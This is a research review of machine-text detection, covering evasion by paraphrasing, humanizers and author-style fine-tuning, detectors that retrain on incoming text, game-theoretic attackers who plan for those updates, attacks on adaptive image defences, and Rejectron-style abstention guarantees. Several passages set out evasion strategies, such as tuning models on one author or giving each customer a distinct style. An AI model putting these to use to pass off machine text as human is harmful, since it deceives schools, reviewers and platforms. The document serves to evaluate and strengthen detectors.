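In the last round of the rewriting game, the updating detector had a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. Sampling error aside, the total variation distance (TV) between human sentences and the rewritten ones was therefore at least 0.89, even though the same prompt had beaten the detector's previous release. Ren and colleagues found more generally that a detector with matching training data could separate human and machine sentences almost perfectly, although they add that untrained readers, themselves included, may find it difficult to tell the sentences apart.

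Some attacks that seem to defeat a detector completely still leave a large difference between machine and human text. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased machine text repeatedly, the AUC of a detector that needs no training fell from 0.965 to 0.252. If the paraphrased text had become like human text, the AUC would have been close to 0.5. At 0.252, the detector rated a machine text as more human than a human text about three times in four. An operator who knew this could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.748. A fixed detector has no way to detect this reversal, but an updating detector can do so by comparing the unlabelled pool with known human text.

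Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found almost the same thing in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*. They tuned language models to evade Fast-DetectGPT, and its AUC on Reddit comments fell from 0.65 to 0.35. The detector's scores still separated machine comments from human ones as well as before, but in the opposite direction.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then tested whether evasion removes a model's writing style. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network trained to convert texts by the same author into similar lists of numbers, whatever the topic. It uses these numbers to compare a new text with 100 examples from the original language model, collected before anyone tuned the model or rewrote its output. Across the existing evasion methods they tested, StyleDetect averaged an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.70 for Binoculars.

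StyleDetect had an advantage because it received 100 examples and the other two detectors received none. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the same examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style, and it averaged only 0.73. The two standard detectors were also weak on these short comments before any evasion, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.79, so the gap overstates the effect of evasion. StyleDetect's own small losses are better evidence. Its AUC was 0.97 or 0.98 without evasion and fell only to 0.96 when the researchers tuned models specifically to evade it. Its lowest AUC, 0.87, came against a tool that rewrites text to match a sample of someone's writing. But Binoculars detected that tool's output more easily, with its AUC rising from 0.79 to 0.92.

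When Rivera Soto and colleagues gave StyleDetect examples from one of three recent models and tested it on text from another, it did nearly as well in most cases as it did with examples from the same model. This suggests that instruction-tuned models share much of their style, which should help a detector whose pool contains text from many of them.

Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, measured the language itself. They tuned Llama 3.1 to prefer human-written news articles over its own versions, then compared its new articles with human ones on a range of grammatical and other linguistic features. A statistic called Pillai's trace summarises how far apart two groups are on many features at once, with higher values meaning greater separation. It was 0.763 before tuning and 0.764 after. Yet Binoculars' F1 score on the same kind of articles,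 averaged over the human and machine classes, fell from 0.99 to 0.33. The tuning had made the articles much harder to detect without making them more human by this measure. (Another version, which targeted the most revealing features, lowered the trace slightly, to 0.714.)

Results also varied with the kind of text. A detector that Pedrotti and colleagues trained on their own data fell from a perfect score to 0.52 on the tuned model's news articles, but only to 0.99 on its scientific abstracts. Ren and colleagues' encouraging results come mainly from abstracts, so machine text may be harder to distinguish from human text in other kinds of writing.

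Other tests suggest that evasion rarely works by matching human text. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) found that close imitations of the human test texts did not evade detectors, but text unlike anything in the detectors' training data did. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting with a small language model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, because the rewriting model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting cut one detector's recall from 99.5% to 67.5%, but it mostly moved scores towards the uncertain middle instead of into the range of human text.

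### Imitating a particular author

Humans have no single style for a humanizer to copy, and Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that general attempts to sound human therefore leave traces. They built a rewriter to reproduce one particular person's style while also evading detectors. It worked much better than general attempts, and on single documents the best of nine detectors scored only slightly above chance.

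Detection recovered when the researchers averaged a detector's scores over several documents, but the speed of recovery depended on the kind of writing. In a test with newer language models, they measured AUC only over false-positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0.5 are close to guessing. The best detector's score on blog posts was 0.59 with one document, 0.87 with five, 0.98 with ten and 1.00 with 25. With ten documents, it was only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. The score on student essays, against the more effective of two versions of the attack, rose from 0.53 with one paragraph to 0.74 with five.

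None of the nine detectors had trained on the rewriter's output, so these results don't show that single documents had become indistinguishable from human writing. StyleDetect's 100 examples were ordinary machine text. Rivera Soto and colleagues didn't test an updating detector, which would have had the rewritten text in its pool.

The most striking case of evasion comes from a study of literary imitation, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked trained writers and language models for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from a prompt, but only 3% of those from versions of ChatGPT that were each tuned on one author's complete works. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%, and neither detector flagged any human excerpt. Tuning a model and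 generating a novel's length of raw text typically cost $81 per author.

However, neither detector adapted, and the tuned models still didn't write like the human imitators. When Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers one excerpt by a tuned model and one by a human imitator, expert readers chose the model's as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. Readers could therefore perceive a consistent difference between the excerpts, although it was that the machine imitated better.

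### A new place or convergence?

The evidence suggests that rewriting with prompts or general-purpose humanizers changes machine text but leaves it distinguishable from human writing. Detectors with access to examples of the rewritten text could usually identify it, and several detectors failed even though a large difference from human writing remained. Updating a detector helps most in this situation.

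It is an open question whether text that imitates a particular author stays distinguishable from human writing. Such text evades detection almost completely, and the evasion costs little, which supports the view that convergence is only a matter of effort. But the 3% detection rate comes from a detector that never trained on such text, so it is compatible with almost any TV. A better test would be to train a classifier on plenty of labelled text from author-tuned models and see whether it can recognise new examples. If it did well, TV would have to be large, and an updating detector would have a difference to learn. If it did badly even with ample data, convergence would be the more likely explanation.

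Even perfect imitation of one author wouldn't match human writing as a whole. If a popular tool wrote exactly like a certain novelist, any one of its texts could be the novelist's own work, but the detector would receive far more texts in that style than people normally submit. The total variation distance between the tool's output and human writing in general would be close to 1. An updating detector could learn to flag the style, but it would then also flag the novelist's own writing.

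To avoid this, a tool would have to imitate many different people, each about as often as that person writes. One that copied each user's own style could come close. The operator would then have to rely on traces the tool left in every user's text, which could be faint. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a language model could ever match human writing exactly, because people write so differently from one another. But a TV of 0.3 would be low enough to make a detector useless if it has to judge one text at a time.

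Human writing may also move towards machine writing, as people pick up habits from the machine text they read. This would lower TV as effectively as better imitation. Ren and colleagues leave open whether human and machine writing will eventually converge, and note that the answer may differ between kinds of writing.

### Grouping texts by author

Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that detectors should judge several documents from a source together. An updating detector also uses a pool of text, but it extracts different information from the extra text.

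When texts come from a known author and share one origin, a detector can combine them as evidence about that origin, so its accuracy can exceed the single-text limit, as in the earlier table. In unattributed traffic, the texts come from many people and tools, so the detector has to judge each one separately. A larger pool helps it find the best rule, but its balanced accuracy on individual texts still can't exceed (1 + TV)/2.

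Suppose again that a phrase appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of rewritten ones, and that a tenth of a pool of 100,000 texts is rewritten. The phrase would appear in 46% of the pool instead of 45%, a difference about six times larger than chance would usually produce. An operator with a precise figure for current human writing could tell that something had changed. They still couldn't classify individual texts with more than 55% balanced accuracy, and a small change in how people write could produce the same shift.

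The evidence supports updating the detector on unattributed text when rewritten text still differs greatly from human text, as it did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. When each text differs only slightly, the evidence supports grouping texts by author instead. An operator could do both by updating the detector on all incoming text and then averaging its scores for each author, but none of these studies tested that combination.

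Many operators already have the records that grouping requires. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that schools keep students' earlier essays, conferences receive several reviews from the same reviewer, and platforms store their users' posts. A public website where anyone can paste in a text has no such records, and an attacker can open a new account with no history.

Their experiment also made grouping look safer than it would be in practice. Each human document came from a different person, so unusual styles tended to cancel out when the researchers averaged the scores. A real student's essays all come from one person, and if that person's natural style scores as machine-like, averaging more essays will make the detector more confident in a false accusation.

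## What can an attacker gain by planning for the update?

Ren and colleagues' updating detector reliably caught rewritten text, but the agent that rewrote it was trying to beat the detector's previous release. An attacker who knows that the detector will retrain on incoming text can try to beat the next version instead. This attacker cares less about whether a text passes today than about whether similar texts will still pass after the detector has learned from them.

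People already choose their actions to trigger a response from other algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) mentions ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would register a shortage of drivers, and came back once fares had risen.

### How speed decides who moves first

In the standard game, the developer (Jury) publishes a classifier and the attacker (Contestant) responds. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on which side updates more often. In their running example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that pass the current filter. But suppose the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week. The old filter then screens a new email for only the first couple of hours, so nearly all the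 clicks the email gets that week depend on how the filter updates in response to it.

Let m be the attacker's way of writing, f the detector, and R(m, f) the attacker's loss, such as the share of their texts that the detector flags. Against a slow detector, a rational attacker chooses m to minimise R(m, f), taking f as fixed. Against a fast one, they minimise R(m, f*(m)), where f*(m) is the detector after the operator has responded to m. The attacker now moves first and the detector responds, so the attacker becomes the leader in the Stackelberg game.

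Zrnic and colleagues' first main theorem, stated informally, is that repeated play between a decision-maker (here, the operator) and agents (the attackers) converges to the equilibrium in which the side that updates more slowly leads. The leader makes the best choice available given that the follower will respond optimally.

The theorem assumes that one side updates much more often than the other. In the proof, the number of updates the faster side makes between two moves of the slower side grows without limit, and in the simulations it was 100 or 200. A fast decision-maker must also reach its best response before the agents move again, and each side must have a single best response to whatever the other does. Agents don't have to predict the update, but they must be "no-regret" learners, meaning that over many rounds their average loss approaches that of the best single choice they could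 have stuck to. The developer of a humanizer could come close to this by trial and error, keeping the styles that still pass weeks later and dropping the rest.

The second theorem shows that both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the agents lead, if the decision-maker uses logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted features) and the agents try to raise their predicted score, though in some cases the two equilibria are equally good. A similar result for linear regression shows how both sides can gain. Agents can shift their features by up to a distance B, and the model refits after they move. The further they shift, the less informative the features become and the less weight the refitted model gives them. With the true relationship scaled to a strength of 1, a shift of m raises an agent's score by m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1.

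Planning for an update can mean making a smaller change. Suppose B is 2. If agents ignore the refitting, they shift by the full 2 and gain 0.4. If they plan for it, they shift by only 1 and gain 0.5, a quarter more. The decision-maker does better too, because the smaller shift distorts the data less. The part of its error that comes from the shift falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

AI-text detection is closer to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, though it isn't exactly one, since a false accusation hurts the operator without helping the attacker. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the opponent's move before choosing and can still use any rule it could have committed to in advance. Speed may matter less when few people are trying to evade detection. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' simulations, the order of play made a clear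 difference when at least half of the agents could manipulate their features, and none when only a tenth could. That simulation had a single feature, so it is only weak evidence about detectors whose pools are mostly human text.

The follower in these theorems also has an advantage over an updating detector, because it minimises its loss on labelled examples. The spam filter, for instance, trains on last week's emails, each labelled as spam or not. An updating detector has to infer the labels from its unlabelled pool, and will fall short of the best response when the pool contains too little rewritten text.

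Whether a detector is faster than its opponents depends on who they are. A student can edit and resubmit an essay many times between two daily updates. If the detector returns its verdict at once, the student still moves last, and the update only affects people who use the same style later. Customers of a commercial humanizer, however, expect it to keep working after the detector has learned from its output, so the theorem describes the humanizer's developer much better than the student, unless the detector's operator withholds verdicts until after the update. Attackers may also choose their own pace, which the theorems don't allow for. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, each has a reason to slow down. In detection, both sides would usually rather respond than lead, so a race to update faster seems more likely.

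### Sideways moves and moves towards human writing

How much an attacker gains by planning depends on which feature values rewriting can give a text. The following example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose that two features describe every text, and that human texts are normally distributed around a centre at (0, 0) and naive AI texts around a centre at (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. A detector trained on these texts flags any text whose first feature is above 1.5, halfway between the two centres. It catches 93.3% of naive AI text and wrongly flags 6.7% of human text.

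Suppose a humanizer moves machine text to (0, 3). The rewritten text looks exactly like human text on the first feature, so the fixed detector catches only 6.7% of it. But it is still as far from human text as before, now along the second feature. A detector that relearns from the pool can put a boundary at 1.5 on that feature and catch 93.3% of rewritten text, while still flagging 6.7% of human text.

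Another humanizer moves machine text to (1, 0), which is closer to human writing. The fixed detector catches 31% of this text. An updating detector can't catch more at the same false-positive rate, because the groups differ only on the first feature and the boundary is already as low as that rate permits. To catch 69% of the rewritten text, it has to lower the boundary to 0.5, where it also flags 31% of human text.

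| Centre of rewritten text | Passes the fixed detector | Passes after the update, same false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), sideways | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| (1, 0), towards human writing | 69% | 69% |

An attacker who looks only at current verdicts would choose (0, 3), because more of their text passes before the update. One who plans for the update would choose (1, 0), because about ten times as much of their text would pass afterwards as with (0, 3). Adaptation works against sideways moves, but not against moves towards human writing, where total variation distance limits every detector.

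The update still makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker can evade a fixed detector by shifting the text in any direction unfamiliar to it, and with a real detector the attacker has thousands of features to choose from. If the detector relearns quickly and well, the attacker has to imitate human writing, which probably takes more effort and may change the content more.

An attacker who plans ahead could also exploit what a detector has forgotten. Suppose everyone has switched to (0, 3) and the detector has relearned from a pool of only this rewritten text and human text. It no longer uses the first feature, so it would catch only 6.7% of the original naive text at (3, 0). An attacker who expects this can return to the old style, then switch again after the next update. The operator can prevent this by keeping older machine text in the pool, as Ren and colleagues did with the output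 of earlier prompts.

However, a detector that keeps checking for old styles misses more machine text. To keep false positives at 6.7%, a rule that flags a text for a high value on either feature has to set both boundaries higher, at about 1.8. It then catches 88% of the machine text in each style instead of 93%. With ten such styles, each extreme on its own feature, the boundary would be about 2.5 and the rule would catch 72%. The loss would be smaller if the styles were further from human writing than in this example. Ren and colleagues separated single sentences almost perfectly, which suggests that styles often are further away.

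### What happened to adaptive defences in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers have had a similar dispute, and most early claims for adaptive defences did not hold up. They usually measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has slightly altered each one. In the common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

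For all nine of the adaptive defences mentioned earlier, Croce and colleagues found that the original papers had overstated robust accuracy. These are four of the results:

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning images with an unlabelled side task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Making the model more confident in its own verdict | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
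| Adding a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

Four of the nine defences, including the last, made the model slightly less robust. One of the nine took 518 times as long as the fixed model to classify an image.

Much of the overstatement came from attacks that ignored the adaptation. The developers of the defence in the last row had tested it partly on images that AutoAttack, a standard package, had altered to fool the fixed model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool the model, so most of the supposedly attacked images were unaltered. In Croce and colleagues' tests, the defended model classified 60.9% of images correctly with this procedure, but 52.2% when they gave it altered versions of every image.

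The defence in the third row adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its original verdict. This almost never changes the verdict, so it can't make the model more robust. It only flattens the scores that many attack programs rely on. An attack that used only verdicts, with up to 10,000 queries, did equally well with and without the defence. This matters for text detection, where users may see little more than a verdict.

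Most of those nine defences process each image separately. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attacks defences that adjust or retrain the model using test inputs, which makes them closer to an updating text detector. These are harder to attack because changing the images also changes the model. The attacker wants a set of altered images, U, on which the model adapted to U, written Γ(U), does badly.

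An attacker can plan for the update by attacking the current model, letting the defence adapt to the result, attacking the adapted model, and repeating. Chen and colleagues call this a fixed point attack. It is often weak because images that fool one model may not fool the model that adapts to them. Their stronger method, the Greedy Model Space Attack, keeps every model from earlier rounds and searches for images that fool all of them at once. Such images are more likely to fool the next adapted model too.

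They tried both attacks on several defences, with these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Fixed model | Attack on the fixed model only | Fixed point attack | Model space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, which retrains on stored examples similar to the test image | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, which makes predictions more confident, as Tent does | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
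| DANN, which makes training and test images look alike to the model | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh random choices | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

DENT's reported gains of more than 20 percentage points shrank to less than 3. An attacker who could collect many images and choose the order in which to submit them broke the defence completely. Earlier evaluations had always kept the images in their natural order. People who submit text to a detector choose their own timing, so assuming natural order would also favour the defence in text detection.

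DANN is the most relevant case for text because its aim is similar to ConDA's. It trains a new model from scratch on labelled images and the attacked test images. It held up well when the attacker targeted one previous model at a time, but robust accuracy fell from 54.0% to 5.5% when the attacker planned for the update by targeting the range of models that adaptation had produced.

The last row shows that retraining can help. The defender makes training's random choices only after the attacker has submitted the images, so the attacker can't know exactly which model they will face. Against the strongest attack tried, this raised robust accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1%. An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), reported a similar gain, from 41.1% to 53.5%, for a method that combines adversarial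 training with matching the model's representations of training and test images. It also proved that, for some problems, a learner can achieve useful robustness only if it uses the test inputs. The researchers acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation.

### Later evaluations

Later results are better, though they're hard to compare with the earlier ones. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines learning from test inputs with the option to give no answer. They tested this defence with an attack they designed for it and with the model space attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier defence. But their measure counts declining to classify an altered image as a success, while the earlier defence had to name the right class. A text detector could also decline to give a verdict, and a teacher might accept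 that, but a machine-written essay would then go unflagged.

Other researchers still rely mainly on attacks that ignore the adaptation. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) defends CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by correcting its internal representation of each image. Under a standard attack, accuracy averaged 80.9% across 13 image datasets, compared with 0.1% for CLIP alone. On one dataset, the corrected model classified 86% of attacked images correctly but only 53% of untouched ones, so the attacked images must contain extra information about the right answer. This is plausible because the attack program uses the true class to push the image away from it, and reversing the push helps to recover that class. An attacker who knew about the correction could avoid leaving this information in the image. Su and Balogh also tested attacks designed for their method, but claim only "nontrivial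 robustness" against them.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) mixes attacked and clean images in the batches that a model adapts to, which is closer to a real pool. But the attacked images were made by attacking other models. The paper calls studying attacks that account for the adaptation "substantially harder" and leaves it for future work.

### How far this applies to text

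An image attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each colour value will affect the model's score, and then make thousands of such changes together. A text attacker can't do this, because words are discrete and a small change to one can spoil a sentence. Ren and colleagues' agent had to try whole prompts and look at the results. But image attackers have to keep their changes almost invisible, while a humanizer can replace every sentence as long as it keeps the meaning. It can therefore make much larger changes, both towards human writing and in other directions.

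Text attackers also know less about the detector, including the random choices in its next round of training. This may not matter if they can build a similar detector themselves, for example from Ren and colleagues' public code. Even then, a prompt that beats the copy after an update may not beat the real detector, whose pool also contains other people's text.

How much an attacker gains by planning probably depends most on the size of the pool. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker altered every image that the model adapted to. A student who contributes a handful of texts to a pool of thousands will not noticeably change the next version of the detector. The student can mostly plan only by guessing what other people will submit and avoiding styles that many of them use. A popular humanizer contributes enough text for the detector to learn its style, so its developer has a much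 stronger reason to consider how the detector will respond.

That developer could also plan for the update without making its text any closer to human writing. It could give each customer a different style, so that no single style is common enough in the pool for the detector to learn. The two-dimensional example doesn't cover this strategy, because it assumes that the detector always finds the best boundary.

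### The frozen target in the text experiment

In the rewriting game, the updating detector stayed fixed while the agent searched for a prompt to beat it. Ren and colleagues say in a footnote that this probably makes their simulation "conservative", because a detector that keeps adapting may be harder to optimise against.

This is reasonable for an attacker who works by trial and error on live verdicts. If the detector changed after every few attempts, much of what the attacker had learned about it would be out of date. A prompt that had nearly succeeded could start to fail because its earlier output was now in the pool.

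High recall after retraining doesn't imply that the detector can keep up with an attacker who plans for the update. The agent searched for a prompt that gave the frozen release low recall, meaning that it caught only a small share of the prompt's text. The researchers then retrained the detector on a pool that included text from that prompt, and in the last round its recall on the prompt was 99.0%. An attacker who anticipated the update would instead search for the prompt with the lowest recall after the detector had retrained on text from it. That minimum can't be higher than the recall for any one prompt, so 99.0% is an upper bound on recall against the best possible plan. The experiment doesn't show how far below this bound recall could fall.

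In terms of the two-dimensional example, the agent's prompts were mostly sideways moves, since a retrained detector could easily tell their output from human writing. The agent had no reason to look for prompts that brought the text much closer to human writing, because they would have been no more successful at beating the frozen detector.

This procedure is also close to a fixed point attack. DANN withstood that kind of attack, but the model space attack later broke it. Good results against a frozen target are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who plans ahead. Positive-unlabelled learning would not necessarily collapse in the same way, because DANN learned from a batch in which the attacker had altered every image, and its attackers knew the method in full detail.

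### The missing test

A direct test would give the agent a working copy of the update procedure. For each candidate prompt, the agent would generate texts, add some of them to a pool, retrain the detector on that pool, and count how many of the remaining texts the retrained detector caught. It would then revise the prompt to lower that count, rather than the number caught by the last released detector. To follow the logic of the model space attack, it would keep the retrained detectors from earlier candidates and favour prompts that beat most of them.

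The agent's copy should use different human texts and different random choices from the researchers' detector, because a real attacker wouldn't have access to theirs. The researchers would then take the best prompt, update their own detector on a pool containing the prompt's output, and measure recall on new texts at a fixed false-positive rate. They would also check again that the rewrites preserved the original content.

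The share of rewritten text in the pool should also vary, since the original pool was mostly machine text. At a share of 1%, the agent's best plan might be to spread its output over many styles. At 50%, this would probably fail, and the agent would have to imitate human writing more closely.

The computing time would be modest. At 20 minutes per retraining, testing 35 candidates (the most the agent needed in any round of the original game) would take about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Training five detectors per candidate, to average out chance differences, would take about 58 hours. Ren and colleagues used 53 hours to train all the models in their prompt experiments. A search for prompts that still work after retraining might need many more candidates, but a university group could still run it.

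High recall in this test would be convincing only if the agent had searched well. Croce and colleagues recommend checking that an attack designed for an adaptive defence does better than one that ignores the adaptation. If the updated detector caught the planning agent's prompts more often than the prompts from the original game, the agent probably searched poorly.

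## Is there a guarantee that holds against every attacker?

A planning agent may fail to find the best attack, so no experiment can rule out that a cleverer attacker would succeed. A proof can rule this out if its assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a classifier can withstand any change to the examples it receives if it is allowed to abstain on some of them. Their main examples were explicit images and lung scans, but the proof covers any task with two classes, including distinguishing human from machine text.

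The classifier needs labelled training texts and the whole batch of unlabelled test texts before it answers. It then makes few errors on the texts it classifies, whatever the attacker has submitted, and abstains on few of the unaltered texts. Either guarantee would be trivial alone, since a classifier could meet the first by always abstaining and the second by never abstaining.

### How Rejectron decides when to abstain

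Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier, h, on the labelled texts.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for an alternative that agrees with h on every training text but disagrees with it on as many test texts as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test texts, abstain on every text where they disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining test texts, and stop when no alternative disagrees with h on more than ε of the batch.

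At the end, h classifies the remaining texts. The method abstains where h and the alternative disagree because both fit the training texts equally well, so the labels can't determine which is right.

Suppose ε is 1% and h passes all 200 rewritten texts in the earlier pool, which also contains 9,000 human texts and 800 naive AI texts. An alternative that flags the rewritten texts fits the training texts just as well, because no training text resembles them. It might also disagree with h about 30 unusual human texts. The 230 disagreements make up 2.3% of the pool, which is above ε, so Rejectron abstains on all of them. If the best remaining alternative disagrees with h on only 60 texts, or 0.6%, that is below ε and Rejectron stops.

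A single rewritten text would never push the disagreement above 1%. Like positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, Rejectron depends on unfamiliar texts arriving in numbers.

### Why seeing everything doesn't help the attacker

In the proof, the operator trains h first. The attacker then receives a fresh batch of test texts from the same source as the training texts, and can replace any number of them with anything. The attacker knows the training texts, h, the true labels and the algorithm. Rejectron makes no random choices, so the attacker can work out in advance which texts it will decline to judge. Most of the adaptive image defences described earlier failed against attackers with this kind of knowledge.

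The limit on errors assumes that the family of classifiers contains the true rule, which labels every text correctly. The true rule agrees with h on the training texts, so the search always includes it. If h were still wrong about more than ε of the test texts, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them. The search would then find the true rule, or one that disagreed with h even more, and Rejectron would continue. So when Rejectron stops, at most ε of the test texts can have a wrong verdict. This holds with certainty for any batch.

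The limit on abstentions does involve chance. Rejectron never abstains on a training text, and the unaltered test texts come from the same source as the training texts. Each text in a fixed region was therefore equally likely to land in either set. If the region contains k texts, the chance that all of them landed in the test set is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. For 20 texts, that is less than one in a million.

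The attacker can influence which region Rejectron chooses, so the proof adds up this chance over every region the algorithm could produce. The number of regions is limited because the family of classifiers is limited and because each round removes more than ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. With enough texts, the total chance stays small, whichever region the attacker steers Rejectron towards.

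### How tight is the bound?

Let n be the number of training texts, and also the number of test texts. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, and δ the chance of failure that the operator accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for this setting states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of test texts with a wrong verdict and the share of original test texts on which Rejectron would abstain are at most

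ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

if the operator sets ε to ε*.

A simple detector might add up 99 weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, which gives d = 100. With 10,000 training texts, 10,000 test texts and δ = 5%, the first term of ε* is 0.5346 and the second is 0.0004. The theorem then allows errors on 53.5% of the texts and abstentions on 53.5% of the unaltered ones, which makes the guarantee useless. With a million texts of each kind, ε* falls to 6.5%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 53 million of each.

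An operator can trade errors against abstentions by changing ε. With a million texts, limiting errors to 1% means the detector may abstain on up to 42% of unaltered texts, while limiting errors to 10% reduces that to about 4%.

A better algorithm couldn't improve these figures much in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, errors and abstentions must together be on the order of √(d/n), whatever the method. Ordinary learning, where the test texts come from the same source as the training texts, has an error rate of only about d/n. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, these rates are 10% and 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real text may be much easier than the worst case, but an operator who counts on that is again relying on experiments rather than a guarantee.

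As in the sample-size bounds for PU learning, ε is measured over the whole batch. If 1% of the texts are rewritten and ε is 1%, Rejectron could let every rewritten text through and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee holds against every attacker, but it offers little protection against those who supply only a small share of the texts.

### What the operator gives up

The guarantee requires a family of classifiers that is simple but still contains the true rule. If the family were flexible enough to memorise the training texts, the search could find an alternative that agreed with h on those texts and disagreed on every other text, and Rejectron would abstain on nearly every new text. At n = 10,000, the bound is above 100% for any d over 350, and a neural network such as DistilBERT is far more complex than that. But a family simple enough for the bound to be useful may contain no rule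 that separates human text from every kind of rewritten text.

The guarantee also weakens sharply if the best classifier in the family makes even a few mistakes. Suppose it is wrong about 1% of both training and test texts. With unlimited data, the bounds that Goldwasser and colleagues prove for Rejectron still allow errors on 30% of test texts and abstentions on 57% of texts like those in training. They also show that in some cases no method can get the sum of these two rates below 3.5%.

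A third problem is that each round of Rejectron must find the classifier with the fewest errors in the whole family, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple families. Training a neural network usually finds a good classifier, but not provably the best one. If the search misses the true rule, Rejectron can stop too early and the limit on errors no longer holds.

Honest writers whose style has changed get little protection. The limit on abstentions covers texts that resemble the training texts. It does not cover human styles absent from them, which the proof treats in the same way as attacks. For styles that have only become more common, a looser limit applies. If Rejectron abstains on 1% of texts like those in training, abstentions on styles that are now up to five times as common can affect at most 5% of current texts.

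Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of Rejectron on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, an attacker found one misclassified image and submitted 3,000 almost identical copies. SelectiveNet, a neural network that can abstain but doesn't learn from the test batch, misclassified the copies. The simplified Rejectron trained a classifier to tell training images from test images and abstained on images that the classifier clearly identified as test images. It achieved low error while abstaining on few ordinary letters. But thousands of near-copies are easy to detect, and the theorem doesn't cover this version because it ran only one round.

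### Later work on the costs

Most later theoretical work has tried to reduce the computation the search needs. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced the search with a weaker kind of learning. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the texts by how h classifies them. Within each part, it abstains on texts that a classifier can distinguish from the training texts, while taking care not to reject the training texts themselves. They also show that the problem remains hard, because an efficient method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for rules that only check whether several features are all present.

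Researchers have since made progress by assuming that the training data follow a convenient distribution. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first algorithms of this kind whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. They work for linear classifiers on normally distributed data and for decision trees on random bits, among other cases. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the search much faster for several families and lowered the bounds on errors and abstentions when the rule is imperfect. In the example with 1% errors, their bound allows about 15% errors and 15% abstentions, instead of 30% and 57%. None of these algorithms assumes anything about the test data, which matters because an attacker can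 change those data. But nobody has shown that the features of real text follow the distributions that the algorithms require of the training data.

A coarser approach accepts or rejects the whole batch. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced algorithms that either certify a low error rate on the test data or report that the data have shifted. A typical one compares the averages of the features and of their products in the training and test data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) provides an efficient algorithm of this type for some neural networks with a single hidden layer, though for predicting numbers instead of classes.

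Rejecting whole batches suits text detection poorly, because a few rewritten texts could make the algorithm refuse the entire batch. Goel, Shetty and colleagues' version tolerates a small shift, but an attacker could cause a larger one. Rejecting whole batches is also no easier in general than rejecting individual examples. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without assumptions about the training data, an efficient algorithm for either task yields an efficient algorithm for the other. They avoid this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner request the correct label of any example it makes up. A detector's developer can't do this, because a made-up list of features has no author and therefore no correct label.

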